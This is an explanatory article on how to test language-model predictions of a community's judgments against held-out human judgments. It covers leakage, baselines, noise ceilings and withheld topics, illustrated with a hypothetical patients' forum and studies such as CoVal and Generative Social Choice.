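# Checking model predictions of a community's judgments against the judgments people actually give

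## What is predicted, and what a check on it must show

Language models can predict how the members of a community would judge a case that nobody has put to them. A case is a concrete situation, or a reply from an AI system, that people can approve or disapprove of. The members first supply evidence of what they think by agreeing on written principles or judging a few dozen cases. The model then extrapolates from that evidence to a verdict on a new case, called an extrapolated verdict. No member has given that verdict, so the practical problem is how to find out whether it is correct.

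Predicting a community's judgments is appealing mostly because there are too many to collect. Online consultations invite participants to submit proposals and vote on one another's, and nobody can read them all. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) examines consultations, the largest of which had 54,421 participants and 4,366 proposals on the future of Europe. Participants cast about 16 votes each, so more than 99% of the possible votes are missing. Platforms increasingly use software to fill in missing votes. An even larger share of judgments is missing for an AI assistant, because it constantly produces new replies and no community can vote on each one.

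The idea, which computer scientists call virtual democracy, is older than today's language models. A system learns each stakeholder's preferences from a sample of choices, predicts how each would rank the options in a new decision, and counts the predicted rankings as votes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system, built from the choices of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, who decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with the donors, volunteers, recipients and staff of a food charity in Pittsburgh. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues learned a single set of weights from 289 online participants and used it to break ties between kidney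 patients.

### A patients' forum and its assistant

In a hypothetical patients' forum, the 10,000 members have agreed on three principles for the forum's AI assistant. It must not tell anyone to start, stop or change a treatment. It must give straight answers and say how sure it is. It must keep what members tell it private unless they agree otherwise. The moderators use a model to predict whether the members would approve of the assistant's conduct in new cases.

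One night a member writes that her new blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy, and asks whether she can skip the next dose. The assistant explains that dizziness is a common side effect in the first weeks, declines to say whether she should skip the dose, and gives her the number of an out-of-hours pharmacist. The rule about treatment supports that reply, but the rule about straight answers counts against it, and nothing in the three principles settles which matters more here. This situation is common. Lee and colleagues observe that people who agree wholeheartedly on a moral principle still tend to disagree about how to put it into practice. The members never wrote down how to weigh the rules, so a model that has only the principles must guess the weighting.

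### Five things a prediction can be about

Suppose all 10,000 members do judge the reply, and 7,000 approve while 3,000 disapprove. "What does the community think?" then has at least five answers:

- One member's verdict. The woman who asked the question may well be among the 3,000.
- The majority verdict, which is approval.
- The average rating. Suppose the members answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve), the supporters are lukewarm and all choose 4, and the opponents are angry and all choose 1. The average is 3.1, a hair above the middle.
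- The approval distribution, meaning the shares of the community that give each possible answer: 70% and 30%.
- The verdict members would reach after reflection. Perhaps a pharmacist on the forum explains that one missed dose of this tablet does little harm and a fall can do a great deal, and after a week of discussion only 45% still approve.

A prediction can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Here is how three crude predictions would compare with the members' first answers.

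| Prediction | Members judged correctly | Majority verdict | Average rating (true value 3.1) | Share approving (true value 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for every member | 70% | right | 4.0 | 100% |
| 4 for 7,000 members picked at random, 1 for the rest | about 58% | right | 3.1 | 70% |
| 3 for every member | 0% | wrong | 3.0 | 0% |

The random prediction matches the approval distribution exactly but contains no information about any particular member. It is less accurate about individual members than the prediction that everybody approves. None of the three predictions matches the verdict after reflection, when a small majority disapproves.

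A model's accuracy on individuals does not determine how accurately it predicts the share of supporters either. If 70% of 10,000 members are supporters, a model that is right about 80% of the members makes 2,000 mistakes. It predicts a share of 50% if all the mistakes are about supporters and 90% if they are all about opponents. Lequeu and colleagues give the example of a consultation in which software infers 75% of the test votes correctly but cuts one popular proposal's approval from 80% to 40%.

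They also looked for the effect in real data from 14 consultations. For each method of filling in missing votes, they measured accuracy on individual votes, averaged over "agree" and "disagree" so that the more common answer did not dominate. They then measured the proportion of proposals whose approval rate stayed within the margin of error of the votes people had cast. Accuracy accounted for about 5% of the variation in this proportion. No method kept the approval rates of 95% of proposals within the margin in any consultation. Most of the methods were older statistical techniques, and the only prompted language model was small and ran on just three of the data sets, so the figures don't show how a leading model would perform. The margin of error is also valid only if the people who voted on a proposal resemble those who did not. Still, the result is a reason not to report only individual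 accuracy and leave readers to infer how well a method preserves approval rates.

Which target matters depends on the use. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), predicted approvals replace the votes of absent voters, so the prediction has to fit each absent person. A moderator who only needs a yes or no can use the majority verdict. But if the same 3,000 members lose every time, a model can predict every majority verdict correctly without showing moderators that they have a permanent minority. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) raises a related fairness concern and proposes keeping a separate model for each voter and letting the models vote, instead of averaging everyone into one model.

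People also easily mistake how many approve for how strongly they approve. Freedman and colleagues gave each type of patient a score so that the ratio of two scores gives the odds that a randomly chosen participant prefers one type to the other. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored about 0.24. Roughly four in five participants would therefore give the kidney to the healthy patient, but, as the researchers point out, this does not mean that saving her is four times as important. The mistake would have made little difference in their application, because evenly spaced scores in the same order produced almost the same matches. It could matter more for the forum, where 70% approval could mean lukewarm support against anger from the other 30%, or enthusiasm against indifference.

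The verdict after reflection is the hardest of the five to check, because the answers people give are only a rough guide to it. According to *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), people may not know what they prefer until someone asks them, and they may misstate it for tactical reasons or out of concern for how they look. In a study by Lee and colleagues, the director of a shelter and food pantry chose between two models of himself. One, which the researchers had trained on his own choices, matched 90% of his answers to new questions. The other, a scoring rule he had written, matched 76%. He chose the rule because he thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. If he was right about himself, the 90% measured how well the model matched answers he didn't stand by. But ten of the 15 participants who faced this choice preferred the trained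 model, many because they had built it last and it reflected their current thinking.

### Scoring a prediction against real answers

Researchers check a prediction against a held-out judgment, which is a real judgment they have kept from the model. The forum's moderators might ask 500 members about 40 replies, show the model the answers on 30 of them, and score its predictions on the other ten. The food-charity study used held-out judgments on a small scale. Fourteen stakeholders each answered 50 new comparisons between two possible recipients of a donation, and Lee and colleagues counted how often each person's model picked the same recipient. The trained models agreed with their stakeholders on between 56% and 94% of the comparisons.

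Such percentages should be compared with a baseline, the score of a simple rule such as always giving the most common answer. Guessing at random between two options scores 50%, so the model that scored 56% did only slightly better than chance. The baseline is higher in the forum, where predicting "they approve" is right for 70% of members on the dizziness case. If members like most of what the assistant does, the same prediction will be right about the majority in nearly every case.

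In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) ran a check of this kind on a language model. They asked 100 US residents to write their views on abortion and rate five statements on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, received a participant's written answers and four of the ratings, and predicted the fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points. When two held-out ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a rule that always predicts the same number.

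That baseline is weak because a model could beat it just by identifying popular statements. So the researchers also compared different people's ratings of the same statement, where popularity doesn't help, and the model still got the order right 83.3% of the time. This second result is better evidence that the model had captured something about the individual participants.

Leakage can make any of these scores misleading. It occurs when the model has had access, directly or indirectly, to the answers researchers score it against. The simplest case is an answer left in the prompt by mistake. Leakage would be harder to notice if forum members had argued about the dizziness case in a public thread that ended up in the model's training data. The model might then repeat a verdict from the thread, and a high score would not show how well it predicts verdicts on new cases.

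A score of 100% is not a sensible target either. A model that gives one answer for the whole forum cannot agree with more than 70% of members on the dizziness case, because the rest hold the opposite view. A model that predicts each member separately could score higher, but some members would answer differently if the moderators asked again next month. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any predictor could reach, given how much human judgments vary. Researchers can estimate it from inter-rater agreement (how often or how closely different people agree on the same case) or test-retest agreement (how often or how closely the same person's judgments agree when they judge the same case twice). An accuracy of 68% may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on the ceiling.

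The reliability of the human scores used to check a model is the share of their variation that is not measurement noise. If the moderators ask only 20 randomly chosen members about each reply, a reply with a true approval rate of 70% will score 60% or below, or 80% or above, nearly half the time by chance. Much of the apparent difference between replies is therefore noise, and failing to predict that noise does not count as an error in the model.

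Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities or shares match the frequencies researchers observe. When a model predicts a 70% chance of approval, members should approve about 70% of the time. A model can be well calibrated with very little information. If 70% of members approve in the dizziness case, a model that assigns every member a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated there, but its predictions don't distinguish the members who approve from those who don't.

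### From a score to a claim about the community

A community's actual collective judgment is often unknown. Noothigattu and colleagues had this problem with data from the Moral Machine. They could test the learning step on simulated voters, whose true preferences they had set. The system picked the right collective winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% with 100. The real visitors had made about 14 comparisons each, which the researchers concede may be too few for accurate models. They could not repeat the test on the real data because nobody knew which option the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen together.

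A single averaged model picked the same winner as the individual models voting together in 98.2% of two-option dilemmas. This figure measures agreement between two computations, so it could be just as high if the individual models were all wrong in the same direction.

The forum's moderators are better placed, because they can put the dizziness case to a few hundred randomly chosen members and compare the answers with the prediction. But for later replies they will have only the model, and one of them will eventually want to tell the members, or a regulator, that "the community would approve". A reader of that sentence cannot tell whether it refers to a bare majority or nearly everyone, whether it refers to first reactions or considered ones, or whether anybody has checked the model on similar cases. What would have to be true to justify that claim?

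## Withholding judgments from the model: people, cases and topics

A good score on held-out judgments supports a claim about new cases only if the researchers held out all the judgments of some cases. Suppose the forum's moderators have asked 500 members about 40 of the assistant's replies. The answers form a grid, with a row for each member and a column for each reply. Hiding entire columns tests whether the model can predict judgments of new replies, and hiding entire rows tests whether it can predict the judgments of new members. Hiding answers scattered across the grid tests only whether it can fill in missing answers for members and replies it has already seen.

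Answers hidden at random are the easiest to predict. If the moderators hide a tenth of the grid this way, the model still has about 450 other members' judgments of the same reply for each hidden answer. If 80% of members side with the majority on an average reply, a program that copies the majority answer in each column scores about 80% without reading any of the replies. If the moderators hide ten entire columns instead, the program has nothing to copy. This second test is closer to what the moderators need, because they want verdicts on replies that nobody has judged.

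| What researchers withhold | What the model can still use | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers from people it knows | The person's other answers, and often other people's answers to the same case | Filling gaps in a survey |
| Every answer from some people | Other people's answers to the same cases, plus whatever else is known about the new people | Extending a survey to members who did not take it |
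| Everyone's answers to some cases | Answers to similar cases | Predicting verdicts on new cases of a familiar kind |
| Everyone's answers on an entire topic | Answers on other topics | Predicting verdicts on a new kind of case |
| Judgments people gave after the model's training ended | Anything public before that date | Ruling out that the model memorised the answers |

Researchers can withhold people and cases at the same time. The moderators might withhold everyone's judgments of ten replies and every judgment by 100 members, then score the model only on how those members judged those replies. That would be the right test if they plan to use the model for the 9,500 members they never surveyed.

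Withholding a topic is a stricter test than withholding cases at random. Suppose 15 of the 40 replies concern treatment, 15 concern privacy and ten concern how sure the assistant sounds. If the moderators hide ten replies at random, some privacy replies will almost certainly stay visible, and the model can learn from them how protective of privacy each member is. If they hide all 15 privacy replies, the model has to infer a member's attitude to privacy from her attitude to medical advice, and the two may be only weakly related.

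### Predicting a fifth rating from four

In the abortion survey, Fish and colleagues withheld each participant's fifth rating and had GPT-4o predict it from the other four and the written answers. The survey presented five statements, each setting out a different position in three sentences. Participants rated each statement from 0 (it captures my view "very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") and explained each rating in their own words.

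The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's written answers, which showed what the person thought about abortion, and four of their ratings, which showed how they used the scale. GPT-4o gives a probability to each possible next number, and the researchers averaged the numbers, weighted by those probabilities, so equal probabilities for only 4 and 5 give a prediction of 4.5. Hiding the rating of each of the five statements in turn for 100 people produced 500 predictions.

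The researchers cared more about the order of the predictions than about their size. They were building a procedure that chooses a short list of statements to represent the participants, and it uses only the order of the ratings. So they compared the predictions in pairs, left out pairs whose true ratings were equal, and counted a tied prediction as half right. GPT-4o scored 86.7% on this measure and seldom got a pair wrong when the true ratings were more than one step apart.

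Most of those pairs are a weak test of whether the model captured anyone's opinion. Five hundred predictions make 124,750 possible pairs, before excluding pairs with equal ratings, and about 79% of them compare one person's rating of one statement with another person's rating of a different statement. A model can order such a pair correctly by identifying the more popular statement or by identifying the more generous rater, which is easy when it has seen four of that person's ratings.

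GPT-4o correctly ordered 83.3% of pairs of ratings given to the same statement, a comparison that controls for the statement's popularity. To control for how generously each participant rates, Fish and colleagues also compared pairs of ratings from the same participant, and the model ordered 87.4% of them correctly. They conclude that the model captures how a particular person relates to a particular statement.

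They are probably right, but the two counts don't quite prove it, because each rules out only one of two shortcuts. A crude predictor could add a person's generosity as a rater to a statement's popularity and ignore everything the person wrote about abortion. It would put the more generous of two people higher on the same statement, and the more popular of two statements higher for the same person, so it could beat 50% on both counts. But it could never predict a reversal, where Anna prefers the first statement to the second and Ben prefers the second to the first. The five statements took different positions on a divisive subject, so reversals were presumably common, and a predictor that always missed them would have trouble reaching 87.4%. The crude predictor's actual score would be a more demanding baseline than 50%.

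Each hidden statement was a new case for GPT-4o because the prompt contained nobody else's ratings. This makes the test harder than predicting a missing rating from other people's ratings of the same statement. But the hidden statement was always about abortion, and the prompt gave the participant's views on abortion at length. There were also only five statements, and GPT-4o had written all of them under instructions to make them broadly appealing. The 500 predictions therefore cover a fair variety of people but very few different cases.

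None of this is a serious flaw for the researchers' own purpose. Their procedure also has the model write statements on a subject the participants have just discussed, and they later had a new sample of 100 people rate the final list. For the forum, the equivalent result would show that a model can predict a member's verdict on another reply about treatment after reading her views on treatment, but not whether it can predict her verdicts on replies about privacy.

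Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia changed both the standard of accuracy and the model's input in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025). The original procedure was mathematically guaranteed to produce a list that represented the participants fairly, but only if the predictions were perfect. The new one allows each prediction to differ from the true rating by up to a fixed amount, β, and the guarantee weakens gradually as β grows. This limit applies to every person and every statement, so the average error of 0.93 points in the abortion survey does not show that β is about 1. The average would also be 0.93 if three quarters of the predictions were off by 0.24 points and the rest by 3.

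Their software, PROSE, also needs only free text from each person. That let them run it, again with GPT-4o, on drug reviews and on a deliberation from Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's statements. But without the example ratings, the model has no information about how each person uses the scale, so the earlier accuracy figures do not carry over. And because PROSE writes new statements, the existing data cannot contain anybody's rating of them. Any figure for how satisfied the reviewers would be with such a statement is a prediction unless someone asks them.

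### Answers the model may already have

Fish and colleagues ran their survey themselves, so the participants' answers were not online when GPT-4o was trained. The researchers have since published the full responses. This is good practice, but anyone who repeats the test with a newer model now has to consider whether that model has trained on the answers.

Leakage from well-known surveys is usually less direct. A model trained on the published results of a national survey may have learned which answers are common, but not how a newly recruited participant will answer the same questions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to measure how much this information improves predictions. In the study, 1,052 US adults completed a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer and then answered questions from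 the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. In the current version of the work, Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, imitates each participant using this material.

The researchers predicted that every participant would give the most common answer to each question in the public 2022 edition of the survey. This was correct 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions that the two surveys shared. Random guessing scored 35% on the full set of 150. A model that had memorized the published results but had no information about the participants could therefore score about 56%. Without that baseline, a reader might take such a score as evidence that the model had information about the participants.

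Near-duplicate questions can also reveal withheld judgments. If two of the forum's 40 replies differ only in the name of the tablet, hiding one and showing the other tests very little, and a random split will often separate them this way. Personality questionnaires contain near-duplicates on purpose, since they measure each trait with several similarly worded questions. So when Park and colleagues tested a simulation on a personality question, they removed the person's answers to every question about the same trait. For the General Social Survey, they withheld the answers they were going to score. They also dropped from the scoring any question that overlapped substantially with another survey question or with a question in the interview script.

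Even then, participants stated the answers to about one in ten scored questions during their interviews, because people volunteer things when they talk for two hours. For about four in ten more, the transcript contained information the model could use to infer the answer. In an example from Park and colleagues, a participant mentions being enrolled in school. Nobody asked whether this person has a supervisor at work, but the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job and therefore no supervisor.

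Whether this counts as leakage depends on the claim. The model is supposed to find answers in the transcript if the claim is that an interview can replace a long questionnaire. But if the claim is that the model can predict a person's verdict on matters she has never discussed, questions she already answered in the interview inflate the score. The forum's moderators have the same problem with frequent posters. A member who wrote last month that the assistant should never discuss missed doses has more or less judged the dizziness case already. The moderators would do better to separately score the cases a member has already commented on and those she hasn't.

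### Results that did not exist during training

The surest protection against memorised answers is to use judgments that people gave after the model's training ended. The largest test that uses such judgments is *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026), which covered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. An earlier working paper by the same team, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), covered 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects.

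In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a text and compare their answers. For example, the forum could show half of a sample the assistant's dizziness reply as it stands, and the other half the same reply with a sentence explaining why the assistant will not say whether to skip the dose. If 70% approve of the first version and 74% of the second, the explanation raises approval by four percentage points.

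To predict such effects, the researchers gave GPT-4 the materials of each experiment and profiles of fictional participants, with details such as age, education and party. They then calculated the difference between the simulated answers to each version. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training, which is strong evidence that the model was not simply repeating results it had read.

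This result is limited because a correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. If every predicted effect were double the real one, the correlation would still be 1. GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. The human forecasters also exaggerated the effects, as the German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*.

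An effect also leaves out the overall level of approval. Suppose a model predicts that 88% of forum members will approve of the reply without the explanation and 96% of the reply with it. The model correctly predicts that the explanation helps, but it predicts an effect of eight points when the real one is four, and its approval rates for both versions are about 20 points too high. A study of this design would count the prediction as a success on direction. Moderators could use such a model to choose between two wordings, but not to estimate what share of members would approve.

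A survey experiment run last month on a familiar political argument is too recent for a model to have memorised, but the model may have read about dozens like it. Drawing on those is legitimate extrapolation, and the moderators would want their own model to do the same. But it means a test based on dates cannot replace one that withholds a topic. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried 15 "megastudies", very large experiments that compare many interventions at once, with 606 effects between them. The correlations were lower there, although pooled expert forecasts did about as badly. The main result concerns Americans reading text and answering survey questions, and the lower correlations on the megastudies are a reason not to generalise it much further.

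A researcher can also record the predictions before anybody has answered. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a study by Monsa, Zohar and Arzy, who had GPT-4 write personality questions from two books and estimate the average answer to each question. They then put the questions to 600 people. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for questions drawn from a psychiatric manual and 0.85 for those from an astrology textbook.

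The answers cannot leak to the model in that design, and the forum could easily copy it. The moderators could save the model's predictions for next month's replies, then ask a sample of members. They should interpret a high score cautiously, though, because the better result came from the astrology questions, so predicting an average answer evidently does not require questions that measure anything real. The researchers caution that accurate averages do not show that the questionnaire captures differences between individuals.

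### From familiar questions to unasked ones

Part of the study by Park and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model loses on a question nobody has answered before. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model, each participant's interview and survey answers, and it predicted 69.0% of the withheld answers correctly. They then trained it further on other participants' answers to the same questions, dividing the participants into five groups and testing on each group after training on the other four. Accuracy rose to 75.2%.

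The first figure is for questions that the model had never seen anyone in the study answer, and the second is for new people answering familiar questions. The gap of about six points is therefore an estimate of how much it helps to have asked other people first, though some of it may come from general practice at answering surveys. Other people's answers helped little when the model was given only demographic details about the individual, such as age and race. The same model trained this way reached 62.2%, compared with 59.3% for always giving the sample's most common answer. A stronger model can make up some of the difference, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.8% without any such training.

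Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, found a steeper drop between new cases and new studies. They gathered 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and trained models on some of them. When the training data included some versions of an experiment, predictions for its other versions improved by 71%. Their strongest model's predictions improved by 36% on entirely new studies. Both figures measure improvement from training, so they don't show how accurate the predictions were. They suggest that about half of the benefit is lost on unfamiliar studies. If the forum's moderators reported only the first kind of test, members would overestimate how well the model handles a new type of request.

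Simulations can lose their whole advantage over predicting the average when the new task is of a different kind. Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games, in which they decided how much real money to keep, share or entrust to a stranger. Interviews and survey answers had considerably improved predictions of people's attitudes, but they did not improve predictions of these choices. No prompted simulation beat predicting the average choice for everyone. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal people's stated values but not how those values translate into behaviour when money is at stake.

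Two other sources support this, though with less detail. Lehr (2024) reported that a chatbot of the time had little success predicting highly novel data. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which "digital twins", simulations of particular people, did not yet replicate those people's views.

The forum's moderators can measure the drop for their own model with the answers they already have. They would first hide 15 replies at random and score the model's predictions, then put those back, hide all 15 privacy replies and score again. Suppose the model gets 82% of the individual verdicts right in the first test and 71% in the second, and that always answering "they approve" would have scored 70% in both. The model would then be useful for more replies of the kinds members have already judged. On a new kind of reply, it would be barely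 better than assuming that everyone approves, so the moderators would need to ask the members.

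## Withheld judgments about how AI systems should behave

The forum's moderators need to predict judgments of an AI assistant's conduct, and a model's accuracy on abortion statements or personality questions is only weak evidence that it can do this. Some researchers have tested predictions against withheld judgments of AI conduct. Their methods differ mainly in what people must provide before anyone can predict a verdict on a new case: criteria for that question, a general set of principles, or fresh ratings of the case.

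### Criteria written for a single question

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge chatbot replies to questions that involve conflicting values. For example, one user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and another wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. For each question, participants ranked four replies, rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. The researchers ended up with 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria.

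They then turned the criteria into a score for any reply to the same question. Each criterion that the reply satisfies contributes its average rating, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The researchers add up the contributions and divide by the highest total a reply could reach. The forum's members might produce these criteria for the dizziness question:

| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution if satisfied |
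|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a pharmacist's number | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Tells her whether to skip the dose | −6 | 16 | −12 |
| Explains that dizziness is common at first | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The assistant's actual reply satisfies the top and bottom criteria, so it gets all 21 possible points and a score of 1. A reply that gave the number and told her to skip the dose would get 4 points and a score of 0.19. Because of the fourth root, a criterion with 16 raters counts only twice as much as one with a single rater.

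Hitzig and colleagues also made a short list of up to four highly rated and mutually compatible criteria for each question. A reply's score on this list is the proportion of criteria it satisfies.

The participants had written their criteria after seeing the four replies, so testing the scores on those rankings would have involved leakage. The researchers therefore ran a separate validation study on 140 of the questions, with 982 raters. Of these, 685 had taken part before and saw only questions they had already worked on. The other 297 were new. Each rater ranked three replies per question: the original crowd's favourite and two rewrites of it by a language model. The model had revised one to satisfy up to three more criteria and the other only to be clearer and more helpful.

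Raters preferred the higher-scored reply in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The result was similar for returning and new raters, so the criteria have some predictive value even for people who did not help write them.

### Why the same scores give 60% and 75%

To calculate that win rate, Hitzig and colleagues split each rater's ranking of three replies into three pairs. They left out pairs the rater ranked as tied and pairs with equal scores, then counted how often the rater preferred the higher-scored reply.

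They also compared the scores with the crowd's overall ranking. For each question, they averaged each reply's position across the raters to get this ranking, then counted the pairs of replies that the scores put in the same order. The share of matching pairs was 0.75 for the full set of criteria and 0.76 for the short list, or about 2.3 of the three pairs per question.

The second result is higher because averaging removes much of the disagreement between raters. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of raters prefer the same reply, and that the scores match the majority's preference in 75% of pairs. The scores then match individual raters only 60% of the time, because they agree with 70% of raters when they match the majority and with 30% when they don't. The real majorities must have varied in size, but the example shows that both published figures can describe the same performance.

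In this example, even scores that always matched the majority would agree with only 70% of individual raters. Hitzig and colleagues therefore plotted inter-rater agreement beside the win rates. They measured how often two people who had judged the same pair of replies chose the same winner. With a 70–30 split, two randomly chosen raters agree 58% of the time, so a win rate of 60% would be slightly better than using one rater's choices to predict another's.

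The 0.75 figure is the relevant one if the moderators must choose one reply for everybody, but the 60% figure is more relevant if they want to tell a particular member which reply she would prefer.

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of winning change as the gap between two scores grows. The higher-scored reply won only slightly more often than chance when the gap was small, but much more often when it was large. The forum could therefore rely on the scores when the gap is large and ask members about the other pairs. The moderators would have to choose the cut-off using one set of answers and check it on another.

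### Three versions of one popular reply

The scores did worse on the original rankings than in the validation study. They matched the original crowd's order on 61% of pairs with the full criteria and 58% with the short list. This is surprising because a method usually does better on the data used to develop it.

Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly because the four original replies had a wider range of scores than the three in the validation study. But wins are more reliable when the gap between scores is larger, so the wider range should have made the original replies easier to order.

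What the raters were comparing may explain this. The original replies came from a model that simulated different points of view, so ranking them often meant choosing between values. All three replies in the validation study were derived from one popular reply, so raters may have mostly rewarded the clearer or more thorough version, and a more thorough reply tends to satisfy more criteria. The researchers warn that a model could raise its score with long, checklist-like replies. Always picking the longer reply would therefore be a more informative baseline than guessing.

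For the forum, the validation study is like comparing three wordings of the reply that refers the member to a pharmacist. The original study is more like comparing that reply with one that tells her to skip the dose. The moderators mostly need help with this second, harder choice, but there is weaker evidence that the scores can help with it. A match of 0.61 means the scores agree with people's rankings on about 3.7 of six pairs, compared with three by guessing, and the people who supplied the rankings had also supplied the criteria.

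One of the three replies in the validation study was also written to satisfy the criteria. Raters were free to dislike it, so this did not guarantee a good result. But an assistant's ordinary replies may differ in ways the criteria don't cover, and the scores could be less accurate for those replies.

The validation study did not test the method on new questions. The method cannot make predictions about a question until people have written criteria for it, because criteria about basic income, for example, cannot be used to score a reply about adoption. The error bars on the win rate allow for similarities among one person's answers, but not among different people's answers to the same question. They are therefore probably too narrow as a guide to how the method would perform on other questions, even after people had written criteria for them. The forum could still use the method for questions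 that come up every week, such as what to do about a missed dose.

### Ranking replies by a general document

A model can apply a general document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, to any question. The Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. CoVal took its participants and questions from an earlier OpenAI study, *Collective alignment* (2025). Researchers in that study gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, and asked it to rank the same four replies that participants had ranked. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

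This is a test on held-out judgments, because the model had to work from the Spec without copying the participants' rankings. But how much the Spec contributed is unclear. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the document, and the model might have ranked many of the replies correctly without it. The researchers could test this by having the same model rank the replies without the Spec, and again with a different set of rules.

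The questions also favoured the Spec somewhat, since the researchers had designed them around its principles. Everyday questions may more often fall outside its rules. Comparing the 80% with CoVal's 60% doesn't show which method is better, because the announcement gives no formula for agreement and the two studies asked people to compare different replies.

Agreement also varied by subject. It was high on the Spec's principles about honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% average is therefore a poor guide to how well the model predicts verdicts on the most contentious replies.

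### Choosing rules because they raise agreement

OpenAI used the disagreements between participants and the ranking model to propose changes to the Spec. In an automated loop, a reasoning model reviewed these cases and the participants' justifications, then proposed new wording. The ranking model applied each proposal, and the researchers selected the ones that improved agreement with the participants' rankings.

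The rankings were a fair test of the original Spec but not of the revised one, because the revisions were chosen using them. Suppose the forum's moderators try 100 amendments to their three principles, and none of them improves predictions in general. Each changes the model's prediction on 40 of 400 comparisons, correcting 20 errors and introducing 20 new ones on average. By luck, the best of the 100 will correct about 28 and introduce only 12. Agreement on those 400 comparisons will rise from 80% to 84%, but the expected gain on new comparisons is zero.

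The risk was probably greatest in a version of OpenAI's loop that examined one conversation at a time, because the model could propose a rule that fitted little beyond that conversation. The changes may still have been good, since researchers also proposed some by hand and internal reviewers considered safety and practicality before the company adopted any. But only rankings that played no part in choosing the rules can confirm that agreement improved, ideally rankings from new people on new questions. OpenAI also says it did not validate its final proposals with the participants.

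An easy precaution is to set aside some of the questions before searching for better rules. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, 2026) did this with three public data sets of people's choices between chatbot replies. Language models read a training set of these choices and wrote principles to explain them. The researchers selected the combination that best reproduced the training choices, then used it to predict choices in a separate test set.

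A model that read the selected principles and picked a reply matched 64.5% of the held-out choices. Adding a step to discard weak principles and rewrite mediocre ones raised accuracy by only one point, to 65.5%. This is a modest result, but the principles were general, so people did not have to write new criteria for each question.

### The same principles, different verdicts

Clifford and colleagues also showed that the verdict predicted from a list of principles depends partly on how researchers combine them. In one method, a model read the whole list and chose a reply. In the other, the model recorded which reply each principle favoured, and the reply favoured by the most principles won. The two methods used identical principles but agreed on only 73.4% of comparisons.

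The judgments also depended on the model. Two different models agreed on which reply a principle favoured 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated judgments by the same model. Rewriting the principles raised the agreement between the two methods of combining them to 78.4%, but the rewritten principles were still open to considerable interpretation.

The dizziness case has the same problem, because two of the forum's rules conflict there. Two models could be given the same members' principles and reach opposite verdicts. A validation result therefore holds only for the principles, the model and the method of combining them that were tested. If the moderators switch to a new model, they need to run the test again.

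People also interpret principles differently. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) includes a survey in which people compared two replies and chose the one that better followed a list of principles. On a set of held-out principles, individual raters matched the most common answer among the other raters 70.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the most common human answer 78.9% of the time, but the margin of error of 10.5 points either way is too wide to show that it did better than a typical rater. On a set of finance questions, individual raters matched the most common answer among the others only 52.2% of the time.

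That survey asked people to consider only the principles, so it tests whether a model interprets them as people do, not whether those people approve of the result. A forum member may accept that the dizziness reply follows the rule about treatment and still find the reply unhelpful.

People may also endorse a principle without having thought about what it implies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues this about abstract principles such as "respect autonomy" and suggests testing them with forced trade-offs, where following one principle means giving up something else. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses existing data to compare what people say they want with what they reward. The 1,396 participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy before rating replies from AI models.

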